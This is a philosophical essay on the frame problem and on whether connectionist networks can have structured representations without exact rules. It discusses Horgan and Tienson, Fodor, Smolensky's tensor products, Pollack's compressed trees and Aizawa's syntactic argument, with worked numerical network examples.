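Even if there is no limit to what might bear on a decision, it does not follow that no rules could handle it. There is no limit to the numbers a person might add, yet a few lines of code can add any two of them. Unlimited input rules out a program only if no general procedure captures how the inputs matter. Horgan and Tienson could reply that numbers all combine in the same way, whereas a fuel pump, a wedding and a quarrel bear on a dinner for different reasons. That is plausible, but it is a further claim, and the evidence for it is again that attempts to write the general procedure have failed.

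### An attempt at a proof

An argument that did not depend on how past programs have performed would be much stronger, and Fodor offered one in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider 2008) reconstructs it in ten steps, using Fodor's example of the forecast and the trip to Chicago.

A classical program responds only to the form of a representation, and the form stays the same wherever the representation occurs. "No wind tomorrow" has the same form whether the person thinking it plans to sail or to drive. Yet the thought greatly complicates the plan to sail and has no effect on the plan to drive. If its effect came from its form, Fodor reasoned, it would have to complicate every plan equally. It doesn't, and the complexity of a plan clearly matters to how people think. So he concluded that thinking responds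 to something besides form, and that the classical theory is false.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that this argument is self-defeating. Fodor defines the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any given theory it is added to. The definition allows this amount to vary from theory to theory. The same number, 3, raises the average when added to 1 and 2 and lowers it when added to 8 and 9. In the same way, a program could combine the unchanging form of "no wind tomorrow" with the unchanging forms of a person's other beliefs and get a different result for each plan.

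The reply seems right, so a program can in principle be sensitive to a whole body of belief, but the reply doesn't explain how a program could do this in a reasonable time. Ludwig and Schneider distinguish Fodor's argument from the problem of relevance, and they do not claim to have vindicated the classical theory. Horgan and Tienson's seven steps rely on the problem of relevance, so the failure of Fodor's proof doesn't undermine them, though they remain an argument from experience.

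Another possible proof would show that the frame problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The title of *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems* links it to the best-known undecidable problem, determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Such a result would be of little use to Horgan and Tienson, because people don't get every case right either, and an algorithm that fails on some cases could still do as well as Omar.

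### What else could explain the failures?

Step 5 attributes the failures of classical programs to their rules, but others have explained the same failures differently. Wheeler (2008) reports in *Cognition in Context* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. If Dreyfus is right, Horgan and Tienson kept part of the cause when they kept representations. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* defends a position between the two. It keeps representations but holds that the mind builds them afresh for each context, through a continual interaction between working memory, long-term memory and outside input. We cannot tell from the failure of classical programs which diagnosis is right, because those programs combined rules, representations and a fixed vocabulary.

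Dietrich accuses Horgan and Tienson of falsely assuming that either classical cognitive science succeeds or their own dynamical approach must be correct. He admits that the classical approach has serious problems, including its failure to explain why human intelligence is so flexible. But he points to hybrids that they never consider. One would use an embodied approach for skills such as walking and structured representations for higher thought, and another would explain structured representations in connectionist terms.

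This objection damages their positive proposal more than their negative conclusion, since dynamical systems appear in none of the seven steps. If a hybrid does its higher thinking by exact rules over representations, then step 6 applies to that part of it. If it has structured representations but no such rules, it is a version of their view. Dietrich partly concedes this when he calls their combination of a language of thought with dynamical systems "something of a hybrid approach", though he complains that they don't explain how to combine them.

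Dietrich also argues that computationalism, the hypothesis that thinking is computing, is only a framework. It doesn't specify which functions the mind computes, or whether the representations are sentences, numbers or networks of concepts, so the failure of some programs doesn't refute it. He is right, but computationalism in this sense is a much weaker claim than the one Horgan and Tienson attack. Dietrich would count a network whose units obey exact numerical rules as computational even if no exact rules connected its thoughts.

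His question of how they could know that thought is too subtle for programmable rules still needs an answer. They can't know it the way mathematicians know that some functions are uncomputable, because mathematicians first define the function precisely and nobody has done that for human thought. At most, they can make a well-supported guess. When able people try different methods on the same kind of problem and fail for years, that is some evidence that the methods share a flaw. That evidence would be stronger if researchers had tried most of the promising kinds of rule, but in the 1990s nobody could say whether they had.

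Step 3 is also less secure than it looks. Stephens (2014) notes that, according to numerous empirical studies, people revise their beliefs in ways that fall "hopelessly short" of the coherence that standard norms of rationality require. If Omar often overlooks the pump, a program doesn't need to consult all its knowledge to match him, and a good set of shortcuts might be enough. Horgan and Tienson can reply that the programs of their time fell far short of even people's imperfect reasoning, but this lower standard makes it harder to believe that no program could ever meet it.

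They also need to explain how people manage. Horgan's answer, developed with other colleagues, is that people can use much of what they know without looking it up. In *The epistemic relevance of morphological content*, Horgan and Potrč argue that belief formation draws heavily on morphological content, which is information that is built into a cognitive system's standing structure and shapes processing without first becoming conscious. Omar's mind already works in a way that takes into account that engines need fuel, so he doesn't retrieve that fact and then apply it. In a summary for a symposium at the Collège de France (2012), Horgan presented the frame problem as the main support for this account of competent belief formation. The account locates the information, but it does not establish that the resulting changes in belief follow no exact rules. The coin sorter with holes of different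 sizes also has its information built in, and it sorts by an exact rule.

### What language models change

When Horgan and Tienson made their case, no machine could sensibly discuss an arbitrary everyday situation. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now do so routinely. When asked whether Omar should book the table, a current model can explain why the broken fuel pump matters and why the full tank makes it matter less, even though no programmer gave it a rule about pumps and dinners. The same model can also answer questions about medicine or contract law, so unlike an expert system, it isn't confined to a narrow domain.

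Language models run on digital computers, so they pose a problem for the boldest claim in the 1996 book, which Dietrich quotes from the first page: "human cognition is too rich to be simulated by computer programs". Read literally, this means that no computer could do what people do, whatever its program. Language models don't refute the claim outright, since they don't reproduce everything in human thought. But the main reason for believing it was the gap between people and computers in handling relevance, and that gap has narrowed enormously.

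Fluent answers about familiar situations are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can judge relevance, because the training text contains many similar situations. A better test would use pairs of unfamiliar cases that differ in one remote fact. For example, the marina's pump could be broken in both cases, with the tank empty in one and full in the other. A model that handles relevance should change its advice when the difference matters and keep it when it doesn't, about as reliably as people do. Models still make mistakes of this kind, and adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem has sometimes caused one. But to show that *no* program could capture how people reason, one would need mistakes that no later program could avoid, and it is hard to see why these would be unavoidable.

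Some researchers still argue that no program could capture how people reason. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Djedovic and colleagues argue that an organism must turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can use rules of inference, and that this ability, which they find even in bacteria, is fundamentally not computational. They could say that a language model's problems are already partly defined, because people have put the situation into words and left out most of what doesn't matter. Omar had to pick the pump out of everything he knew, whereas the question given to the model mentions it. This difference is real, but it is smaller when people give a model a vague task and leave it to search for the facts itself.

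Horgan and Tienson's seven steps support a narrower claim, that no *representation-level* program could do what people do. Elsewhere in the book they say only that thought does not conform to "programmable representational rules". A computer running a language model follows exact instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of those instructions is about wind, boats or dinner. Similarly, a weather program can simulate a storm by calculating pressures and temperatures at millions of points, without containing any rule about storms. Horgan and Tienson could accept that a computer might simulate a mind in this way, unit by unit, and still deny that any program captures the mind's steps from thought to thought.

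Horgan and Tienson could use language models as evidence for step 5. Researchers spent decades writing representation-level rules for common sense, with limited success, and made much faster progress once they trained networks instead. This gives their diagnosis some support, but not much, because the newer systems also had far more data and computing power. Nobody knows how well a classical system would do if it could learn its rules on the same scale. Training may also have given the networks exact representation-level rules that no one has yet identified, and if Aizawa's syntactic argument is sound, such rules must exist.

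Dietrich would count language models as a triumph of computationalism as he defines it, since everything they do is computation. He observed that all connectionist work up to that time was "completely computational", and he challenged the dynamical camp to build a working model of any aspect of cognition. He imagined the result as an aquarium of coloured oils that would run together into black sludge. But Horgan and Tienson's dispute with classicism is about whether the computation follows exact rules at the level of what the model represents, and a model could give good answers either way.

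## How could a network respect structure without applying rules?

If no program takes a person from one thought to the next, something else must, and it must be orderly enough that the next thought usually makes sense. Horgan and Tienson looked for it in the mathematics of dynamical systems. They proposed that experience shapes the space of a thinker's possible states, so that her state tends to move from a question towards a reasonable answer, much as rainwater runs down a slope to the sea.

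### Marr's levels, revised

Marr separated the function a system computes, such as a cash register's addition, from the algorithm that computes it and the machinery that runs the algorithm. But an algorithm is a list of discrete steps, so anyone who describes the mind this way assumes that it runs a program. In *Levels of Description in Nonclassical Cognitive Science* (1993), Horgan and Tienson trace this assumption to the classical AI of Marr's time and set out alternatives.

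Horgan and Tienson (1998) summarize their own three-level account in a commentary on the philosopher Tim van Gelder. The top level describes a thinker in psychological terms, the middle level in purely mathematical terms, and the bottom level in terms of physical parts. Classicists fill the middle level with rules for manipulating symbols, but Horgan and Tienson allow other kinds of mathematics, including the continuous kind that physicists use for moving bodies. One of their examples is a network that distinguishes underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes.

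| Level | Marr | Horgan and Tienson | The sonar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The function computed | Transitions between cognitive states | An echo leads to the verdict "mine" or "rock" |
| Middle | The algorithm | A mathematical design, such as a dynamical system | Activation patterns move towards one of two end states |
| Bottom | The machinery | Physical realization | The hardware that carries the activations |

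Van Gelder also thought that minds are dynamical systems, but Horgan and Tienson objected that he merged the top two levels. In the kind of model he favoured, a person's preference for each option might be a number that rises and falls according to an equation until one option passes a threshold. An exact equation about preferences is an exact law about psychological states, and Horgan and Tienson suspected that human thought is "too complex and too supple" for such equations, for much the same reasons that it is too complex for programmable rules. In their view, the exact mathematics applies to activations, while the laws about preferences are soft.

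### Thinking as movement through a space

A very small sonar network might have one unit for "rock" and one for "mine". Its state at any moment is a pair of activations, such as (0.6, 0.5), with the rock unit first. Each possible state is a point in a square, which is the network's state space. A network with 1,000 units has a state space of 1,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture but works the same way.

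Suppose the activations change at each step as follows, with any result above 1 cut to 1 and any result below 0 raised to 0:

new rock = 1.5 × rock − 0.5 × mine

new mine = 1.5 × mine − 0.5 × rock

The network moves from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.45), then to (0.75, 0.35), (0.95, 0.15) and finally (1, 0), where it stays. This path is a trajectory, and its end point is an attractor, a state towards which nearby states move. The attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The network ends at (1, 0) whenever the rock unit starts out more active and at (0, 1) whenever the mine unit does.

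Training changes the weights, which moves the boundaries between basins. If the mine unit's influence on the rock unit changes from −0.5 to −1, the network moves from the same starting point of (0.6, 0.5) through (0.4, 0.45) and (0.15, 0.475) to (0, 1). It now classifies the input as a mine on evidence that slightly favours a rock, which is a sensible bias for a ship.

Horgan and Tienson explain the full-sized sonar network in the same terms. Training gradually reshapes its state space until the patterns from rocks all start in one basin and the patterns from mines in another. The network's success depends both on the shape of the space and on which points in it represent which things. In NETtalk, the network that pronounces English, the hidden-layer patterns for similar pairings of letter and sound lie close together, so the network treats similar cases alike.

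All of this is compatible with exact representation-level rules. The small network began with the rule "settle on whichever has more support". After the change of weight, its rule is to report a mine if the mine unit's activation is more than about 71% of the rock unit's. No unit stores either rule, but each rule describes the network's classifications exactly.

Horgan and Tienson need a space whose basins have no such short description in terms of what the states represent. A network with thousands of units could have such a space, but the mathematics doesn't show that human minds have one. Beer, himself a dynamicist, similarly argues in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

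### Storing structure in a grid of numbers

Horgan and Tienson's first tenet requires representations with syntax, which "rock" and "mine" lack. A network that only activates its patterns for Ann and Bo cannot distinguish the thought that Ann loves Bo from the thought that Bo loves Ann. One solution is to give each position its own units, as NETtalk does with a separate pool of input units for each of seven letters. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) showed how all the positions could share the same units.

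His method treats a thought as a set of roles, each with a filler. Let the filler (1, 0) stand for Ann and (0, 1) for Bo. For the roles, let (1, 0) stand for agent, the one who loves, and (0, 1) for patient, the one who is loved. The method binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The four products form a matrix with one row for each number in the filler's vector. This matrix is the tensor product of the two vectors.

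- Ann as agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- Bo as patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Adding the two grids cell by cell gives the whole thought, except for the verb, which the example leaves out because it is the same in both thoughts. Multiplying the combined grid by the agent vector gives the agent. This means multiplying the first number in each row by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results.

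| Thought | First row | Second row | Grid × agent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann loves Bo | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0), which is Ann |
| Bo loves Ann | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1), which is Bo |

The two thoughts have the same parts and use the same four units, but they are different patterns, and a simple calculation recovers who loves whom.

This recovery is exact because the two role vectors don't overlap. If the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the grid for "Ann loves Bo" would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the agent vector would give (1, 0.6), which is Ann plus 0.6 of Bo. Smolensky proved that the size of this error depends on how far the role vectors overlap, and that exact recovery is still possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Here, multiplying the grid by (1, −0.75) gives exactly (1, 0), which is Ann.

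If there are more roles than role units, some leakage is unavoidable, but the errors build up gradually. Smolensky's formula gives an average leak of about 0.08 between randomly chosen roles over 100 units. At that rate, the expected leaks add up to the size of the right answer once a structure has about 13 bindings. He calls this estimate very conservative, since leaks in opposite directions partly cancel.

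### Why distributed structure is not enough

Tensor products provide structured representations, but a network that uses them can still follow rules. In the original example, the grid for "Ann loves Bo" has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying it by a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps its columns, which gives the grid for "Bo loves Ann". The same matrix works for any two fillers, including people the network has never represented before. A network with this matrix as its weights therefore follows an exact representation-level rule that turns "X loves Y" into "Y loves X".

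Overlapping roles don't make the rule softer. When the patient vector is (0.6, 0.8), a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) exchanges the roles without error. If the roles are too crowded for exact recovery, the network will sometimes make mistakes, but nothing about Ann, Bo or love explains them. These mistakes resemble Maria's stroke more than her diet, so a quasi-exceptionless law allows them.

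Smolensky found matrices that exactly perform some of the basic operations of classical programming, such as removing the first item from a list or taking the left or right branch of a tree. A network that stores its thoughts as tensor products could therefore run a classical program on them. He thought it should use soft constraints instead. That is a further hypothesis about how the network processes its representations, since the tensor product format is compatible with both kinds of processing.

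### Pollack's compressed trees

Tensor products also grow quickly when one thought contains another, as in "Cy believes that Ann loves Bo". If every filler and role is a list of 100 numbers, a single binding takes 10,000 units, and binding the result to another role takes a million. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack designed a network that avoids this growth by storing trees of different sizes in the same small number of units (Pollack 1988, *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*).

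The network in his experiment had 20 input units, 10 hidden units and 20 output units, and he trained it to reproduce its input as its output. Because all the information had to pass through the 10 hidden units, they came to hold a compressed code for the whole input. This code is half the size of the input, so it can serve as half of a new input. The network can therefore compress a pair, combine the result with something else, and compress again.

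Pollack used grammatical categories instead of words. A sentence such as "the old dog sat on the mat" goes in like this:

1. Compress the adjective and noun ("old dog").
2. Compress the determiner with the result ("the old dog").
3. Compress the other determiner and noun ("the mat").
4. Compress the preposition with that ("on the mat").
5. Compress the verb with that ("sat on the mat").
6. Compress the results of steps 2 and 5 into a code for the whole sentence.

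The final code is still only 10 numbers. The second half of the network turns it into approximate codes for "the old dog" and "sat on the mat", and repeating the process recovers the individual categories.

Training was unusual because the codes were part of the training data, so each change of weights also changed what the network had to reproduce. Horgan and Tienson describe a technique of this general kind, the "moving target strategy". The representations and the shape of the state space develop together until they are "made for each other". This strategy suits their account because nobody designs the representations first and then writes rules for handling them.

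Pollack's network learned to store all seven trees in its training set, along with their subtrees. Its codes for phrases of the same type were similar, and one hidden unit seemed to separate sentences from everything else. But it did much worse with new trees. Pollack combined codes in pairs, kept the combinations that the network could compress and reconstruct accurately, and used these to build larger trees. He reported two interesting new ones, with the structures of "the dog on the mat in the hall" and "the old dog chased the cat", among "many silly ones".

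He concluded that compositionality, the ability to build complex representations out of parts, was "settled" but systematicity was not. He hoped better training or a larger network would help. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) find it generally unclear whether this and several similar models met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and note that no major classicist had conceded in print that any of them did.

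For Horgan and Tienson, Pollack's network illustrates structure without hand-written rules better than it illustrates soft laws. When it fails to reconstruct an unfamiliar tree, the cause is its limited memory. It has no other beliefs or desires that could give it a reason to depart from the usual pattern.

### Knowledge that nobody looks up

Suppose Priya has eaten lunch with her colleague Tom for years, and Tom is deaf in his left ear. This fact could lead her to sit on his right in several ways. She might think "he can't hear on that side" as she approaches the table, which is a representation that is active for a few seconds. Or she might have the sentence "Tom is deaf in his left ear" stored in memory, where it has no effect until something retrieves it and she works out what to do.

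The third possibility is that years of lunches have changed her, so that when she sees Tom at a table she simply goes to the chair on his right. The information affects what she does, although nothing in her mind represents it at that moment. Horgan and his colleagues call this morphological content, from morphology in the sense of form or structure, because the information is in the standing structure of the system. Horgan has also applied the idea to moral principles.

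In a network, passing thoughts correspond to patterns of activation, and morphological content corresponds to weights. Smolensky (1988) writes in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that connectionists usually regard the weights as encoding a system's knowledge, and he compares their role to that of the program in an ordinary computer. After retraining, for example, the small sonar network has a weight of −1 that embodies a policy of erring on the side of caution about mines, but no pattern of activation stands for that policy.

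Even when a stored sentence is inactive, a computer can retrieve, copy, or delete it without changing anything else. But a weight in a large network usually contributes to many responses, so no separate part of the network holds the fact about Tom.

Morphological content is an attractive answer to the frame problem because a network can use relevant information without first searching for it, and such a search could take too long. When activation passes through a network with 10,000 weights, all 10,000 affect the result, however many facts are relevant.

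However, the information must already be in the weights. Omar has had years to absorb the fact that engines need fuel, but he heard his neighbour complain about the marina pump only once, and he has to remember it at the right moment. Horgan could say that hearing the complaint also changed the standing structure of Omar's mind. He would then need to explain how a single remark can make such a precise change, which has no effect until a dinner depends on a boat. Priya can also tell a new colleague which side to sit on, so a full account must explain how she can state what is built into her when she needs to.

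### Do the parts do any work?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, object that the parts of a tensor product cannot affect what the network does. When a classical machine stores the sentence "Ann loves Bo", it also stores the symbol "Ann", a physical item that can cause the machine's next step. In a tensor product, the pattern for "Ann" need not be present anywhere. It appears only when a further process extracts it, so it can't cause anything before then.

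The grid for "Ann loves Bo" has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it is the sum of the bindings of Ann and Bo. But you get exactly the same grid if you bind the filler (0.6, 0.8) to the role (0.6, 0.8), bind (0.8, −0.6) to (0.8, −0.6), and add the results. So the four numbers alone don't determine that Ann and Bo are the real parts.

The best reply is that the rest of the network determines which parts count. If its other weights extract fillers using the agent vector, replacing Ann with someone else in the agent role will change what happens next, which is good evidence that the role has a causal effect. Similarly, when a flute and a cello play together, their sounds combine into one pressure wave, and no portion of the air carries only the flute. Yet a tuning fork will vibrate if the wave contains a component at the right frequency, so a component can have effects without occupying a place of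 its own.

Fodor (1997) renewed his criticism in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* after Smolensky claimed to have solved the problem in principle with vectors that encode classical trees. A vector can encode a structure without having it. A library's catalogue number can encode a book's subject and author, but the number has no effect on a reader who doesn't know the system. The tuning-fork reply therefore works only for networks whose later processing depends on the encoded roles.

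Fodor and McLaughlin also complain that a designer could wire such a network either to be systematic or not to be. Smolensky's method shows that systematic networks are possible, but it doesn't explain why everyone who can think that Ann loves Bo can also think that Bo loves Ann. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to classicism, since a programmer could write a classical program that accepts one sentence and rejects the other.

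If the parts do have effects, classicists can argue that the network is just another way of realizing a language of thought. Aydede argues this in *Language of Thought*. In his view, the language of thought hypothesis does not require a system to store the parts of a representation side by side, so networks that explain systematicity support the hypothesis. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, makes the same point by restating Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Horgan and Tienson can accept all this, because they never wanted an alternative to the language of thought.

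The clearest proof that the parts of a tensor product matter is an operation such as the role-swapping matrix, which responds only to the roles, but such an operation is also an exact rule. Horgan and Tienson need a process in which the structure of a thought regularly affects what follows, but no formula that a programmer could state determines what follows. Someone who thinks that Ann loves Bo might expect a wedding or feel sorry for Ann, depending on what else they know, and would think something different if the thought were that Bo loves Ann. People seem to think in this way, but neither Smolensky's matrices nor Pollack's experiment shows a network doing it.

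### Cognitive forces

Horgan and Tienson describe such cases as a competition between cognitive forces, as when Maria's thirst pushes her towards the refrigerator and her diet holds her back. Dietrich calls this a metaphor. He grants that it points to a real fact, that mental causes tend to produce their effects but can fail to, but he thinks it adds nothing to that fact and describes it as "an IOU they hope to be able to cash later". He also points out that dynamical models have done well with walking and similar skills, but not with higher thought.

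We can define the force of a consideration more precisely as the difference it makes to the network's trajectory. With its original weights, the small sonar network settles on "rock" when it starts from (0.6, 0.4). If a new piece of evidence raises the mine unit by 0.3, the network starts from (0.6, 0.7) and settles on "mine". But the same evidence added to (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.9, 0.4), and the verdict is still "rock". Anyone who has the network can measure this force, which depends on the rest of the network's state, as Horgan and Tienson would expect.

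The definition doesn't make the laws soft, because this network still follows the exact rule that the stronger side wins. Horgan and Tienson also can't take the comparison with mechanics much further, since an exact rule for combining thirst and diets would undermine their view. Dietrich's complaint is still justified for real people, because nobody has a map of Maria's state space, and saying that her diet exerted a stronger force than her thirst only means that she stayed in her chair because of her diet.

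## Do exact rules for the units imply exact rules for the thoughts?

In 1988 Horgan and Tienson raised an objection to their own view, called the syntactic argument. A network's units obey exact rules. If some of the network's activation patterns are thoughts, exact rules for the units seem to imply exact rules for the thoughts, and then no network could have representations without rules. Horgan and Tienson believed they could answer this objection, but Aizawa argues that they can't. He suspects that the same problem arises for anything physical, including brains.

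### The argument

In the version that Aizawa quotes, the argument has three steps:

1. Exact rules determine what each unit does.
2. If the network has structured representations, exact rules also determine which activation patterns realize which representations.
3. Together, these two sets of rules yield exact rules about the representations alone.

Nobody disputes the first step. The second is less secure, because an activation pattern may only roughly resemble the usual pattern for "dog", and there may be no precise degree of resemblance at which it stops being a thought about a dog. Any rule about dog-thoughts would then be vague in borderline cases. But this wouldn't help Horgan and Tienson much, since soft laws fail because of things like competing desires, not because their concepts are vague. So we can reasonably grant the second step and ask whether the third follows.

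### A network that runs away from dogs

Aizawa starts with a network of two input units and two output units, each of which is either off (0) or on (1). There are four input patterns, and each could lead to any of four output patterns, so networks of this size can behave in 4⁴ = 256 different ways. He picks one of them and assigns meanings to the patterns:

| Input | Meaning | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
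| 00 | No dog is present | 00 | Do not flee |
| 01 | A dog is on the right | 11 | Flee |
| 10 | A dog is on the left | 11 | Flee |
| 11 | Dogs are on both sides | 11 | Flee |

Each row gives a rule, such as "if a dog is on the left, flee". If the last three input patterns all mean "a dog is present", the four rules reduce to two. No unit stores these rules, but an animal with this network for a brain would obey them unless something like a stroke or a passing car interfered, so they are quasi-exceptionless.

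Aizawa then extends the method to other networks. More units make the table longer. If the units behave randomly, the rules include probabilities, for example that the animal flees from a dog on the left nine times out of ten. Such a rule is as exact as the law of radioactive decay. Hidden units need no rules of their own unless they represent something, in which case the network has one table from the input thoughts to the hidden thoughts and another from the hidden thoughts to the output.

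Aizawa needs the second table because of an objection about chess. A table that paired every position on the board with a move could describe a player's choices perfectly, but no one thinks such a table governs her mind. Aizawa agrees, and says that any version of the syntactic argument that implied it did would be fallacious. His tables cover only single steps from one representation to the next. A player may notice that her bishop is pinned before she decides on a move, and a table that omitted this thought would leave out part of how she plays.

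This answer works well if the steps are small. But between one thought and the next, a network may have thousands of hidden units that represent nothing. The second thought could then depend on the first in as complicated a way as a good chess move depends on the position. A table for that single step would explain what governs the network no better than the chess table explains what governs the player.

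### Describing the network and governing it

Aizawa expects some readers to deny that his rules govern anything, and he challenges them to explain governing in a way that allows soft laws to govern a network but excludes his table. This is a fair demand, since it would otherwise be easy to hold his rules to a higher standard than Horgan and Tienson's.

The difference can show up in learning. Suppose two simple networks each have a single output unit, which makes the animal flee when its total input is above 0.4. In the first network, a dog on either side contributes 1. In the second, a dog on the left contributes 1 and a dog on the right 0.6. Both networks flee from any dog, so they have the same table. Now a trainer gives each network one lesson that a dog on the right is harmless, using the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3. The lesson lowers the right-hand weight by 0.3 in both networks,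 to 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The first network still flees from a dog on the right, but the second doesn't.

The two networks had the same thoughts, the same table and the same lesson, but later behaved differently. Even if the lesson simply replaced one table with another, as Aizawa could say, the original table doesn't determine which new table a network gets, because that depends on the weights. If learning is part of psychology, the table leaves out something that helps govern the animal's mental life.

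Others have challenged the way Aizawa finds rules in networks. *A defence of connectionism against the "syntactic" argument* (2001) does so on functional and methodological grounds drawn from the practice of cognitive modelling. In the dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, Guarini rejects the common idea that networks differ from classical models by lacking explicit rules. Guarini argues instead that networks cannot be understood as implementing another kind of rule, which the dissertation calls a tacit rule.

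### Two networks with the same training

Horgan and Tienson's main reply to the syntactic argument begins with a network trained so that input A leads to state C and input B leads to state D, where C and D are incompatible. They ask what the network will do if it gets A and B together. A might be the thought that a dog is growling, B the thought that the dog is on a lead, C fleeing and D staying.

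Suppose a network adds up a score and goes into C if the score is positive and D if it is negative. In one network, A has a weight of +2 and B a weight of −1. In another, the weights are +1 and −2.

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | +2, so C | +1, so C |
| B alone | −1, so D | −2, so D |
| A and B | +1, so C | −1, so D |

Both networks obey "A leads to C" and "B leads to D", but they disagree about a growling dog on a lead. Horgan and Tienson point out that two networks of the same design can differ in this way if their training starts from different small random weights. A learning rule that changed weights only after wrong answers would leave both networks as they are, since neither makes a mistake on A or B alone. Horgan and Tienson conclude that, given only that the input is A and B, there is no determinate fact about where the system will settle. Tienson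 told Aizawa that they meant this literally, not merely that an observer wouldn't know.

Aizawa answers that each network has a definite response to A and B together. The first always goes into C, and the second always goes into D. The two generalizations about A and B don't settle this because they describe each network incompletely. He is right, because two programmers could write classical programs that responded the same way to A alone and to B alone but differently to both together, and no one would conclude that those programs followed soft laws.

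The reply would be stronger if the variation occurred within a single network. For example, a network might give A a weight of +2, B a weight of −2, and a third unit a weight of 1, where the third unit's activation is either +1 or −1. With A alone, the score is 3 or 1, so the network always goes into C. With B alone, it is −1 or −3, so the network always goes into D. With both A and B, it is +1 or −1, so the third unit determines whether the network goes into C or D.

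If the third unit represents something, such as whether there is a fence to hide behind, there is an exact rule that mentions the fence. But if it represents nothing, thoughts A and B together sometimes lead to C and sometimes to D, and nothing the network represents determines which. The same total cognitive state then has two realizations with different effects. Horgan and Tienson's 1993 paper on levels of description (reprinted in Bermúdez 2006, *Philosophy of Psychology*) allows this, because it holds that many mathematical states can realize the same thought.

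### "Flee or do not flee"

In Aizawa's example of such a case, the dog network behaves as before, but both 00 and 01 mean "no dog is present". The animal stays where it is when the pattern is 00 and flees when it is 01. His method combines two rules with the same "if" part into one rule with an "or", giving "if no dog is present, flee or do not flee". He counts this as a quasi-exceptionless law, because whenever no dog is present, the animal does one or the other.

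That is true, but it would also be true of an animal that fled at random or never fled at all, because no possible behaviour could break the rule. In a larger network, a rule with an "or", such as "If A and B, then C or D", is informative if the network could have gone into a hundred other states. But each additional realization that leads somewhere new adds another alternative and makes the rule less informative. The alternatives also multiply over several steps. If every thought in a chain can have two successors, ten steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different trains of thought, though the network's actual activations take it through only one of them.

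We can state exactly when the "or" is unnecessary. Let *r(x)* be the thought that activation pattern *x* realizes, and let *f(x)* be the pattern that follows *x*. There is an exact rule that takes each thought to a single next thought if and only if, for all patterns *x* and *y* that realize thoughts:

if *r(x) = r(y)*, then *r(f(x)) = r(f(y))*

The condition requires that different realizations of the same thought always lead to the same next thought. In Aizawa's example, 00 and 01 violate it. When the condition fails, the node-level rules and the scheme of interpretation still yield an exact list, but only of the thoughts that can come next. The third step of the syntactic argument is therefore correct in a weak sense for every network, and in the stronger sense only for networks that meet the condition.

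A classicist might reply that programs can also leave outcomes open. Horgan and Tienson note that a classical program may include an occasional "dice throw", such as looking up an entry in a table of random numbers. But such a program has definite odds for each outcome, while the dog network may have no definite odds. Suppose 01 occurs whenever there is a cat on the right. Then how often the animal flees when there is no dog depends on how many cats live nearby. The odds would change in a different neighbourhood even if the network stayed the same.

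The cat example also suggests a better reply for Aizawa. If 01 reliably occurs when there is a cat on the right, it is natural to say that 01 represents a cat. The animal would then have two thoughts instead of one, and the rules for its thoughts would be exact again. To avoid this, Horgan and Tienson need realizations that differ in their effects but not in what they represent. But if the difference in effects makes psychological sense, that is a reason to treat it as a difference in content, and otherwise it looks like a glitch.

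In Aizawa's version there are no cats, so the flight without a dog looks like a glitch. No belief or desire explains it the way Maria's diet explains why she stays in her chair. So "flee or do not flee" isn't a soft law in Horgan and Tienson's sense. It means only that no exact rule about what this network represents predicts what the network will do, which supports their second tenet but not their third.

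### When is a list a program?

Horgan and Tienson can also appeal to tractability, since they do not count a bare list of inputs and outputs as a program. Aizawa's table for the dog network looks very much like such a list.

He has several answers. The first is that appealing to tractability can't save the most important part of the theory. Even if his tables are too unwieldy to count as programs, they are still quasi-exceptionless, so thought in a network would obey exact but unmanageable laws, not the soft ones Horgan and Tienson wanted. This is a good point about their third tenet, but it doesn't affect the second, which denies only that *tractable* exact laws govern thought.

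His next answer is that a list *is* a program. Pascal, a programming language, has a CASE instruction that pairs each possible value of a variable with an action. A programmer could put the whole dog table into a single CASE instruction, and a sequence of such instructions is also a legal program. Aizawa also cites Rogers's standard textbook on the mathematical theory of computation, in which an algorithm must have a finite number of instructions but there is no fixed limit on how many.

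Complexity theory was developed to separate manageable problems from unmanageable ones, but its test can't be applied to a typical network. The theory measures how quickly the time or memory a program needs grows with the size of the input. If the time grows as *n²*, an input of size 50 takes 2,500 steps, and theorists usually call the problem tractable. If it grows as *2ⁿ*, the same input takes over a million billion steps, and they usually call the problem intractable. Aizawa points out that a typical network has a fixed number of input units, so it handles inputs of only one size and there is no growth to measure. The time it takes at that size is consistent with many different growth rates.

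This is correct for a single network, but we can also compare networks of different sizes. Suppose a designer builds networks with *n* input units and *n* output units, with every input unit connected directly to every output unit. Each network has *n²* weights, but if each input unit can be on or off, a table for the network needs *2ⁿ* rows, one for each input pattern. With 50 input units, the network has 2,500 weights and the table has over a million billion rows. As the networks grow, the table soon becomes too long to write down, although the network is still easy to run.

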